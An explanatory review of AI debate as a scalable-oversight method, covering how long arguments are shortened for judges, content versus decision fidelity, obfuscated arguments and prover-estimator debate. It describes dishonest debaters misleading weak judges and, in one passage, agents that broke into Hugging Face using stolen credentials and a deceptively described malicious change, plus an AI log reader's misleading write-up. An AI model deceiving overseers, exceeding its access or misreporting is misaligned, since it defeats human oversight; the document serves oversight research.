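# AI debate as a method of oversight: how long arguments are shortened for judges and what the shortening loses

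## Why debate is used to check AI systems, and why judges need shortened arguments

AI debate is a proposed way of checking the work of AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who supervise them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge decides which side is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers class it as a method of scalable oversight, which lets a weaker supervisor evaluate a stronger AI system's work.

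Debate could help people judge AI work that is too long for them to check in full. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that one contract does what the client asked for, and a developer who wants to train the system needs verdicts on many. A second AI system can help by looking for flaws. It has to find only a few bad lines, and a lawyer who reads them can soon tell whether they defeat the contract's purpose.

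The fault-finder may be mistaken, or may raise false alarms because it is rewarded for them. So the drafting system is allowed to answer and the fault-finder to reply, which makes the exchange a debate.

### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the full transcript and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. One side gains what the other loses. Over many repeated games, each debater is trained to make the statements that win.

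Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their own answers, which can be the same. Experimenters often assign one true answer and one false one, so they can count how often the judge picks the true one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used this method with claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words, and both wrote at the same time, so neither could reply to the other within a round.

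In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge's verdicts determine the debaters' rewards. One debater solves a mathematics problem, and the other, the critic, looks for faults in the solution. A weaker model then judges the exchange eight times. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both rewards are used to train the single model that plays the two roles.

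Once training is over, the debates can stop. Irving and colleagues expect the finished system simply to state its answer, and they hope training has taught it to give answers that would hold up if an opponent challenged them.

### The claim underneath

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They call this an empirical matter, and it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

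The argument for debate is that a liar has to keep the lie consistent with everything around it, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in which two players see a photograph and the judge does not. Suppose the photograph shows a cat. The honest player says that the middle of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The other player, who has to maintain that the animal is a dog, cannot admit this and says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually the liar has no plausible story left, and the honest player reveals a single pixel and wins.

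If the claim holds, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. If it fails, the same training rewards skilful deception. There is good reason to be wary, because a judge can settle a dispute about a photograph by checking a pixel but has no comparable check for a dispute about monetary policy. Irving and colleagues themselves worry that judges may believe whatever they want to hear, which would make a falsehood the judge already accepts very hard to dislodge. Seven years later, Shah and colleagues still treated the claim as an open question and a major focus of research.

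Recent evidence is mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, the share of people choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards, an improvement but still a poor rate for anyone relying on the verdict. Weaker AI judges mostly did not improve. The researchers also had panels of three AI judges discuss the debates. On panels made up of copies of one model, judges who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that this could challenge the hypothesis. This challenge seems weak, since the judges were largely following the majority and the pattern reversed on panels of different models.

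### Consultancy and information asymmetry

To test whether a second debater helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In earlier work described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The judge may question the consultant, but nobody has a reason to contradict it. In one experiment that *Confirmation bias* reviews, judges agreed more readily with stronger consultants and became less accurate as the consultants improved. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in a study with human judges, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to show the judge that evidence.

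To test debate before superhuman debaters exist, Irving and colleagues proposed using debaters that know more than the judge rather than debaters that think better. The debaters read or see a source that the judge cannot, a design known as information asymmetry. In their experiment, the source was an image of a handwritten digit. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. Given six pixels picked at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program picked the pixels, the honest one won 74.4% of games, and 88.9% if the dishonest one had to commit to one false digit at the start. Neither program could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose misleading pixels.

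Any test in which the judge sees only extracts is also a test of shortening. Carro and colleagues instead hid nothing from their judges and relied on the debater being a more capable model than the judge.

### Why length is a problem

From the start, Irving and colleagues had a partial answer to the problem of long arguments. They held that arguments usually grow long because they branch, and that a debate follows only one branch. For example, when asked where someone should go on holiday, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters don't discuss the beaches, the temperatures or the merits of Hawaii. If both choose their strongest points, that one line of argument is evidence about all the arguments they could have had.

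Even a single line of argument can be long. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. Human judging also costs money, and training requires many verdicts, so they suggested training a model to predict human judges' verdicts and using it to decide most debates. For the people who still read debates, attention is a tighter limit than cost. Carro and colleagues gave limited attention as their reason for capping turns at 100 words, and they lowered the cap to 50 words in group discussions between one person and two AI models.

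Weak AI judges cope badly with long inputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested Kev-4B, a small "decision model" that picks from fixed options instead of writing out a judgment. Each item gave it a long context and two responses to choose between. At about 4,000 tokens (word fragments, so perhaps 3,000 English words), it chose correctly 78.0% of the time, about level with much larger models. At 8,000 tokens, its accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower. Those two results are based on 59 items each. It scored 44.4% at 64,000 tokens, but that was four correct out of nine items, too few to be reliable. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% throughout.

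The position of the evidence also matters. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that a decision model and two large language models all did worst when the sentence that settled the question was near the middle of the text, which is where an objection midway through a long transcript would be. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that all three kinds of automatic evaluator they tried performed sharply worse on long records of AI agents using software tools.

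*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared AI judges across six datasets and found that the effect of length varied between them, so length alone does not explain how accurate a judge is. On a dataset of subjective preferences, some judges were more accurate on the longer texts. None of these tests involved a debate, in which an opponent might draw the judge's attention to the buried sentence. The results are fair support for keeping a weak judge's reading short, but they don't establish how short it should be.

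Overseers now face far more text than they used to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run and often many millions of tokens long. This was too much for them to read, so AI agents did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators found even samples of that analysis hard to check.

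This was log review rather than debate. There were no competing answers to choose between, and no opponent was assigned to contradict the AI readers, but their errors are still instructive. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reader's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no outright lie in the write-up but still judged it substantially misleading.

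AI readers do better on narrower questions. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several models on transcripts in which human reviewers had already marked misbehaviour. When set to wrongly flag 5% of the transcripts without misbehaviour, the strongest models caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its abilities. Trying to catch the rest produced more false alarms.

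### Four ways of shortening

The information a judge loses depends a good deal on who shortens the argument. When the designer sets a word limit, the debater chooses what to cut and drops whatever seems least likely to help win, which may not be what matters least. Kenton and colleagues limited critics to between 50 and 150 words because critics without a limit won by sheer length, but they concede that the limit sometimes kept a critic from explaining enough.

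A debater can also quote the source, so the judge sees selected passages instead of the whole text. In several reading tests, software checks each passage against the original. This guarantees that the quotation is in the source, but the debater can still leave out context, for example by quoting a character's denial and omitting the confession two pages later.

One way to shorten an argument is to let the opponent choose which step the judge checks. One side sets out its reasoning, the other names the step it rejects, and the judge looks only at that step. Irving and colleagues give the example of a critic who claims that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is a particular lemma on page 1729. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a very broad class of problems, the number of bits of a debate a judge must inspect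 grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed amount of reading. This method doesn't help if the argument contains an error that neither side can locate, which researchers call an obfuscated argument.

Summarising is the loosest of the four methods. A summary is a shorter text written to stand in for the transcript or a source document, and because its wording is new, software cannot check it simply by matching it against the original. It therefore matters who wrote the summary and whether the side it disadvantages can object. A summary by a debater is advocacy, and the 2018 proposal allows for this by letting the opponent challenge any part of it. A third model may favour neither side, but if it writes after the debate has closed, neither debater can point out what it missed. The judge may also summarise the speeches itself, a habit that *Debate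 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) links to debates that fail to help.

### Faithful to the text, or to the verdict

Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether the buyer under a long contract may cancel after one late delivery, and the two debaters produce six sentences between them:

> Clause 12 lets the buyer cancel after any late delivery. The buyer must give written notice within ten days. The standard letter in the annex counts as written notice. The supplier has been late only twice in five years. Schedule F suspends clause 12 for the first three years. The contract runs for two years.

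If a summary omits only the sentence about Schedule F, everything in it is still true. But a lawyer who reads it will conclude that the buyer may cancel, which is the opposite of what a lawyer would conclude from all six sentences.

Content fidelity is how far a summary keeps the claims, objections, qualifications and balance of the original. Decision fidelity is how far a reader of the summary reaches the verdict that the full text would have produced. The summary keeps five of the six claims, so it scores well on a simple count, though checking whether each side's objections survived would reveal the omission. It fails on decision fidelity because it doesn't give the lawyer the right answer. A summary can also score badly on content and well on decision fidelity. One consisting only of the last two sentences would lose two thirds of the exchange and still give the lawyer the right answer.

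A summary with perfect decision fidelity leads the judge to the same verdict as the full transcript, even when that verdict is wrong. To isolate the effect of the summary, an experimenter has to collect verdicts from one group that reads the transcript and another that reads the summary, then compare both with the truth. No published experiment appears to have done this for an AI debate. The nearest evidence comes from summaries of parliamentary debates, public consultations and other documents, where the readers are seldom judges choosing between two answers and the speakers were not AI systems trained to win.

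## A debater's summary that the opponent can challenge

Some questions, such as whether a drug works, may depend on dozens of trials, but a debate that follows a single line of argument can examine only one of them. Irving and colleagues proposed that one debater should summarise the evidence and the other should be able to challenge any part of the summary. The proposal builds on their account of how a short debate can stand in for a much longer argument.

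### One path through a tree of arguments

Everything that debaters could say about a question forms a tree. The possible answers branch from the question, objections branch from each answer, and replies branch from each objection. For a serious question, the tree is far too large to read. A debate, such as the holiday debate about Alaska and Bali, follows one path through the tree, and the debater whose turn it is picks each branch.

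The judge can learn something about the rest of the tree from that path because the debaters want to win. When the passport objection to Bali fails, the judge can infer that the objections the first debater passed over were probably no stronger. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation. One game between two strong players is evidence about which first move is best, and a novice can count the final score. The inference depends on the debaters' skill, since the judge learns little from the path if a debater overlooks the best objection.

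Certain rules keep the debate to one line of argument. First, a debater who switches arguments loses. If the first debater suggests Alaska, the second replies "Bali", and the first then switches to Hawaii, the second should win. Second, a debater needs to defeat only one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made several. In competitive debating, by contrast, judges penalise a team that leaves points unanswered. Irving and colleagues suspect that people may find the second rule unintuitive. A judge who was moved by one strong point may still believe it after the opponent has shown that a weaker one was misleading.

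The debate ends when one debater believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because a judge who has forgotten about passports might feel sure as soon as someone mentions Bali.

Some arguments are long because each step depends on the one before, as in a calculation. Irving and colleagues turn these into trees as well. One debater states the result at the halfway point, and the debate continues with only one half. Twenty halvings reduce a calculation of a million steps to a single step.

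### Ten studies, eight in favour

Suppose Alice and Bob (the names Irving and colleagues give their debaters) are debating whether most of ten published studies support a drug, and the judge has no time to read the studies. Alice says in her summary that studies 1 to 8 found that the drug worked and studies 9 and 10 did not. Bob, who has read the same studies, challenges her claim about study 7. Alice replies that patients on the drug recovered four days sooner. Bob answers that this was true only of patients under 40, and that the comparison across all patients found no difference. They now disagree about one row of one table, which the judge has time to read.

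If the row shows no difference, the summary was false and Bob wins. The judge has checked only one row, but Alice could not know in advance which one, so she had a reason to summarize all ten studies accurately.

Bob's win does not settle the original question, though, because most of the studies (seven of ten) still support the drug. Irving and colleagues would tell the judge to punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if that leaves the question unanswered. That makes sense in training, where the aim is to make Alice careful over many debates, but it would be less satisfactory for a doctor who held one debate to decide about one drug.

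Bob needs his own summary to defeat the claim about "most" studies. He might say that studies 3, 5 and 7 all fail, which would leave five of the ten in favour. Alice can then challenge whichever of his three objections looks weakest. If study 5 is sound, at least six studies support the drug and she was right.

Irving and colleagues also suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence. If Alice says she is 60% sure about study 7, Bob can attack her only for being overconfident. The researchers wanted experiments before anyone relied on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

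The procedure can work for far more than ten studies. With a thousand, Alice could state a total for each half of the list, Bob could pick the half he disputes, and ten rounds of this would narrow the dispute to a single study. They would need to name each group of studies in a way the judge understands.

Debate can also handle an answer that is too long to read. Irving and colleagues imagine someone asking for a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. The debaters choose their answers at the start and reveal small parts of them as they argue. The judge never reads most of the 100 pages and relies on the opponent to point out a bad page.

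Irving and colleagues say that a summary the opponent can challenge works perfectly when the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition. They do not know whether it gives the right result in general. Results from different studies often can't simply be added. If studies 2, 4 and 6 all used the same group of patients, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, even though Alice's count of eight is correct and each line of her summary is true. Bob then has to challenge the way she combined the studies, and the judge has to understand why shared patients matter.

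An omission can be harder to catch than a false statement. Suppose the manufacturer ran an eleventh trial, found no benefit and never published the result. If Bob knows about the trial, he can dispute Alice's claim to have covered the evidence, and the two can debate that claim. If he does not know, he finds nothing in the summary to dispute, and the judge may trust it more than before because an opponent looked for faults and found none.

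If Alice knows about the trial and Bob does not, she can win by not mentioning it. Irving and colleagues suggest two partial safeguards. The first is to use the same model for both debaters, so that neither is more capable. The second is to give each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They expect this would make intentional lies easy to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute. Access to the activations might also reveal a deliberate omission. Neither safeguard helps if both debaters are unaware of the trial, but then a full transcript would not mention it either.

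### What the complexity result covers

Irving and colleagues argue mathematically that a limited judge could oversee much more capable debaters. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that decides whether a statement is true. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Computer scientists use this as a rough test of whether a program is practical.

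On its own, H can answer only the class of questions known as P. If a debater supplies a solution, x, and H only has to check it, the range widens to the class NP. A large sudoku is a familiar example, since filling in the grid is hard and checking it is easy. Now Bob may reply to Alice's x with an objection, y. Alice is right about the question, q, if she has an x that survives every possible y:

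∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

The symbols mean "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts". Further rounds extend the chain and let debate answer harder questions. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because computer scientists had already shown how to write any PSPACE problem as a chain of this kind that ends in an easy check. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices.

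For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to 2³⁰, or roughly a billion. She also states how many are in the lower half of that range, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a half whose count is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge exposes the error by testing whether it is prime. If Alice's total is right, she can give correct counts in every round, and Bob has no wrong count to pick. Her total summarizes about a billion facts, but the judge only has to do some arithmetic and one test to check it.

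The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. It also assumes a judge who suits the problem and follows the rules without error. The simple halving method fails when chance is involved. If Alice has to report the outcome of a random process, she can choose random events that each look plausible but together produce a very improbable result, and Bob has no false step to point to.

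Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle if the debaters are strong enough. How much of the transcript the judge has to read is a separate question.

### Errors that nobody can locate

In the prime-counting debate, Bob may have to do most of the counting himself to know which half is wrong. Real debaters cannot always do that much work. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called the resulting problem "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater can divide an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent who knows one of them is wrong cannot tell which.

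*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from Barnes. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. A quick calculation called the Miller-Rabin test shows both debaters that the claim is false but does not reveal the factors. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of the intervals contains an actual factor. Bob has to choose an interval to dispute, then a smaller one within it, and so on. To choose correctly every time, he would have to factor the number.

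The drug summary can fail in the same way. Suppose national hospital records show too little improvement for all eight favourable studies to be right, and that exactly one is wrong, but nothing in the published papers indicates which. If Bob has to challenge one study and picks at random, he will choose a sound one seven times out of eight. In those cases, Alice will defend the study successfully, and the judge will accept a summary that both debaters know to be false.

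If Bob could win just by saying that there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob could say so about any long argument, including a correct one, and the judge could not tell whether he was right. In the drug example, a more flexible debate could let Bob present the hospital records as separate evidence. But an expert's doubt often comes from a trained sense that the result cannot be right, which a lay judge cannot check.

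The worry also has experimental support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation emerged naturally in the experiments Barnes reported, and they think debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. In an online comment, Irving wrote that later experiments on scalable oversight have lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscation. Good results in those experiments are therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

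One earlier response, from 2024, made debaters write out the complete argument in a form a person could check. In a debate about software, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. An honest debater can then win efficiently, but has to produce the long text that the debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Estimating instead of pointing

Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, relieves Bob of having to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

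1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. He can say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, which determines whether the main claim would hold. Alice gains, at Bob's expense, if the result departs from his earlier probability in the direction she predicted. She loses if it departs in the other direction.
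5. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue, and Bob's probability for it becomes the next one she tries to fault.
6. In the last round, a human judgment about one small claim replaces the random draw.

Suppose Bob gives a 30% probability that most of the ten studies support the drug, but his probabilities for the individual studies imply 90%. Alice says the 30% is too low. If the draw makes the main claim true, she gains 0.7, and if it makes the claim false, she loses 0.3. Her average gain is 0.6, which equals the gap between Bob's two figures. The protocol multiplies these amounts by a factor that grows each round.

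Suppose Alice falsely claims that all eight favourable studies are right, and neither side can find the flaw. Bob gives each study a one-in-eight chance of being the faulty one. This fits his view that the overall claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. If she pursues one study, it will probably be sound, and Bob's seven-in-eight estimate that it is sound will be too low by only an eighth. If she repeats the move inside that study, the error shrinks to at most about one part in 64, so she earns very little from the false claim.

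The same reasoning could help with omissions. If one in five lists like this one turns out to be incomplete, Bob can say there is only an 80% chance that this list is complete, even if he doesn't know about an unpublished trial. But he can learn that rate only from cases in which somebody eventually found what was missing.

Bob might also try to defeat a true claim by giving it a low probability. An honest Alice then challenges whichever of his probabilities is furthest from the truth. Bob either moves towards the truth at some point, which makes him inconsistent, or keeps lying until the human judge exposes him. Later rounds carry more weight, so Alice's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

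### What stability requires

This defence of true claims fails if Bob can split one large error into many tiny ones. Suppose a correct proof has 1,000 steps and would fail if any of them were wrong. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that every step is equally likely to be it. He has then rejected the whole proof, but his probability for each step is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice has almost nothing to correct in any one step.

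Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing. A small ρ means that the conclusion can survive some mistakes. In their example, two thirds of the studies on a drug support it. That majority disappears if a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, change sides. Choosing that quarter at random and switching it would give each favourable study a 25% chance of changing but would always overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

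For the ten studies, ρ depends heavily on how the summary is worded. The claim that most of them support the drug fails only if at least three of the eight favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 8/3, or about 2.7. The claim that all eight are right fails if any one is wrong, so ρ is 8. For the 1,000-step proof, ρ is 1,000.

If Alice cannot find a sufficiently stable way to divide up a true claim, the protocol may reject the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, because an honest Bob can still defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable. But the protocol could also reject a lot of sound reasoning, especially in mathematics. They suggest that debaters might supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use this protocol only for less exact ones.

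An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the others, and this led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim separately.

### What remains unproved

When the conditions hold, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth to which the debate divides the claim. If she answers only 70% of questions correctly, a good enough Bob can hold her average reward to about 70% of that amount, plus a small margin. Training can use this difference to favour correct answers. The guarantee applies to averages, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

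The largest gap concerns Bob's strategy. The proof constructs it by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure. They prove that a strategy of manageable size exists, but not that training would find it.

Whether Bob's task is manageable also depends on q, the number of subclaims Alice uses at each level. The bound on the size of his strategy includes the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theory treats q as a small constant, but the protocol saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than q, so keeping q small enough for Bob's task to be feasible can limit the gain from stability.

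Alice must also know the correct answers to her own subclaims. Irving stressed this requirement in his comment because, without it, someone could rewrite a problem algebraically so that it appeared to have plenty of independent evidence, and therefore stability, even though Alice could not answer the resulting subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not know whether stability is strictly necessary, and they leave experiments with language models to future work.

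Anyone who hopes to learn from the debate also learns less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the argument and counterargument of the 2018 version. Bob gives a probability instead of explaining his objection to study 7, so the judge never hears about the patients under 40.

### Whether people can judge the small parts

Every version of debate described here ends with somebody judging a small claim. Irving and colleagues imagined two debaters disputing a very long proof in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debate might narrow to whether "the free functor from sets to groups is unique" follows from three statements that both sides accept. A judge who knows basic mathematics could see that it does without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a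 statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw. A sound argument can also fail if the judge rejects a premise that both debaters accept.

Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. If judges often mistake a halving of risk for a large benefit, even when the original risk was tiny, Alice can learn to steer debates towards such figures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic errors in human input as a problem that future protocols should address. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements. Prover-estimator debate tries to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments but assumes that the human input is good.

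Irving, a co-author of that safety case and now chief scientist at Resolution, remains optimistic about the larger project. In August 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, at the ILIAD III conference. According to an edited record by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. Even if Irving is right about the difficulty of the whole task, people could still misjudge many of the small claims on which debates end.

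## Letting the opponent point to one disputed step

Even when a debate comes down to one small claim, the judge may have to read a great deal to reach it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the input and the transcript that a judge must inspect to always decide correctly.

The input is the material the question is about, such as a contract or a set of studies. The judge can use each bit it reads to decide where to look next. The verdict must be right for every input, whatever a dishonest debater writes, provided the other debater plays well. The debaters can write as much as they like, because the measure counts only what the judge reads.

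### One gate in a million

Most of the saving comes from cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other names one wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent the calculation as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Everyone knows the circuit's layout, but the debaters disagree about its final output.

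Suppose a small circuit has the inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1. Gate A is an AND gate on the first two and gives 1. Gate B is an AND gate on the last two and gives 0. Gate C is an OR gate on A and B, so the circuit's output is 1. Alice claims that it is 0. If she reports A and B truthfully and writes 0 for C, Bob points to C, because an OR gate with a 1 among its inputs cannot give 0. If she also writes 0 for A, C is consistent with its inputs, but the error has moved back to A. Bob can then point to A, because both of its inputs are 1 and Alice cannot change them.

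The same reasoning works for a circuit of any size. If every gate's value followed from its inputs, every value would be correct, including the output. So if Alice reports a false output, at least one gate's value must not follow from its inputs, and Bob names that gate. If she writes the true values and they contradict her claim, Bob names the output gate. If her claim is right and she writes the true values, any gate Bob names will pass the check, and she wins.

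For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, or 1,048,576, it takes 20 bits to write the number of one gate. The judge reads those 20 bits, the value Alice gave for that gate (one bit) and the values of its two inputs (two bits):

log₂(2²⁰) + 3 = 23

In general, the judge needs at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates in the circuit. Alice has written more than a million bits, but the judge reads only 23, and 20 of those only give the location of the disputed gate. For a circuit of about a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits.

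Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a game closer to following one path through a tree of arguments. The debaters start at the circuit's output and take turns choosing which of a gate's two inputs to follow, until they reach a bit of the original input. Nobody writes out the whole calculation, and the judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit plus the input bit at the end. This works well when the circuit has few levels, but for a million gates in 1,000 levels, the judge might have to read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 under cross-examination.

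### What the bound covers

Alice can also write out the judge's own reasoning, listing every step from the transcript to a verdict. Bob then names one step he disputes, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning takes a polynomial number of steps, the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits.

The converse also holds. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each location based on the bits already read, has fewer than 2^ℓ possible places to look. If ℓ grows only logarithmically, the number of places is polynomial, so the debaters can leave out the rest of the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge can decide a problem with a logarithmic number of bits exactly when it belongs to PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE, the class in the 2018 result, by letting the program use a table of polynomial length, prepared in advance for each input length.

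Counting the possible places also gives a lower limit on how many bits the judge needs. If every one of n input bits can affect the answer, the judge must be able to look at any of them, which takes at least log₂ n bits. To decide whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s, the judge needs at least 20 bits. Cross-examination uses 23, because a circuit of about a million gates can compute the answer. A judge who chooses places at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs 17.

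For a million-bit input, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of about 20 bits of reading, and 43 if checking the debate takes n² steps for an n-bit input. Their claim that only around 20 bits are needed, however complex the problem, is therefore too optimistic.

An older theorem gives an even smaller count. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) showed that, for any problem in PSPACE, a judge who flips a logarithmic number of coins can decide the debate by reading a fixed number of its bits, however long it is. But that count excludes the bits of the input. In AI oversight, the input is often what nobody has time to read, so the 2026 measure is more useful.

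### A pointer and a summary

A summary and a pointer to one disputed step both shorten what the judge reads. A summarizer decides what to leave out, often before anyone has raised an objection, whereas an opponent picks the disputed step after reading the whole argument and gains by finding the weakest one.

In the contract example, the summary misled the lawyer by leaving out Schedule F. Cross-examination would catch this only if the argument included a step that Schedule F contradicts. Alice cannot leave a gate out of a circuit, because everyone knows the layout, but in a legal argument she could cite clause 12 and stop there. The rules would have to make her add a step such as "nothing else in the contract suspends clause 12", which Bob could then dispute by citing Schedule F.

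If Bob disputes a sound step in Alice's argument, the judge sees that the step is sound and Alice wins, so choosing a bad step to dispute hurts the side that chose it. A bad summary can hurt either side, and its author may lose nothing.

But the judge learns far less from a pointer than from a summary. A lawyer who reads a fair summary of the contract also learns about the ten-day notice period, which may matter next month. The judge can learn which side won from 23 bits, but almost nothing else about the calculation. Cross-examination can therefore have perfect decision fidelity with hardly any content fidelity.

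Even if Bob disputes only one step, Alice has to write the full transcript before he chooses it, or she could change her earlier values to answer his objection. Bob then has to search everything she wrote. The measure counts none of this work, which could be substantial even if AI systems do it.

Choosing extracts without an opponent offers less protection. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses asking an AI agent to select a few key papers from a large body of safety research. Reviewers would have less evidence to combine but would have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers mattered.

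Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a way to test condensed research, which they leave to future work. One agent would run a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a larger collection. A second agent would then try to predict the original collection's conclusions from the new studies alone. Its success would be a rough measure of decision fidelity, but would not show whether the original conclusions were right.

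### From gates to sentences

Like the 2018 theorem, these results assume all-powerful debaters. Bob doesn't need that much power to check a million gates, since an ordinary computer can do it in under a second. He may need it for the hardest problems in PSPACE, where nobody knows a practical way to play the debate well. Ordinary arguments can also be obfuscated, which leaves Bob with no step to point to.

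Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had already designed debates for debaters with limited computing power, but for a narrower class of problems. Whether the judge's reading stays logarithmic under such limits is an open question. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, also doubt that real debaters will be equally able or that one of them will be truthful. If Bob is weaker than Alice, he may miss the one step he needs to dispute.

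Sentences are also harder to check in isolation than gates. Suppose one step of the contract argument uses "late delivery" to mean that the goods left the warehouse late, and another uses it to mean that they arrived late. Each step may be sound under its own definition, yet the conclusion may be false. Bob can expose this by pointing to both sentences. If the meaning shifts gradually over forty pages, he may have to show the judge most of those pages.

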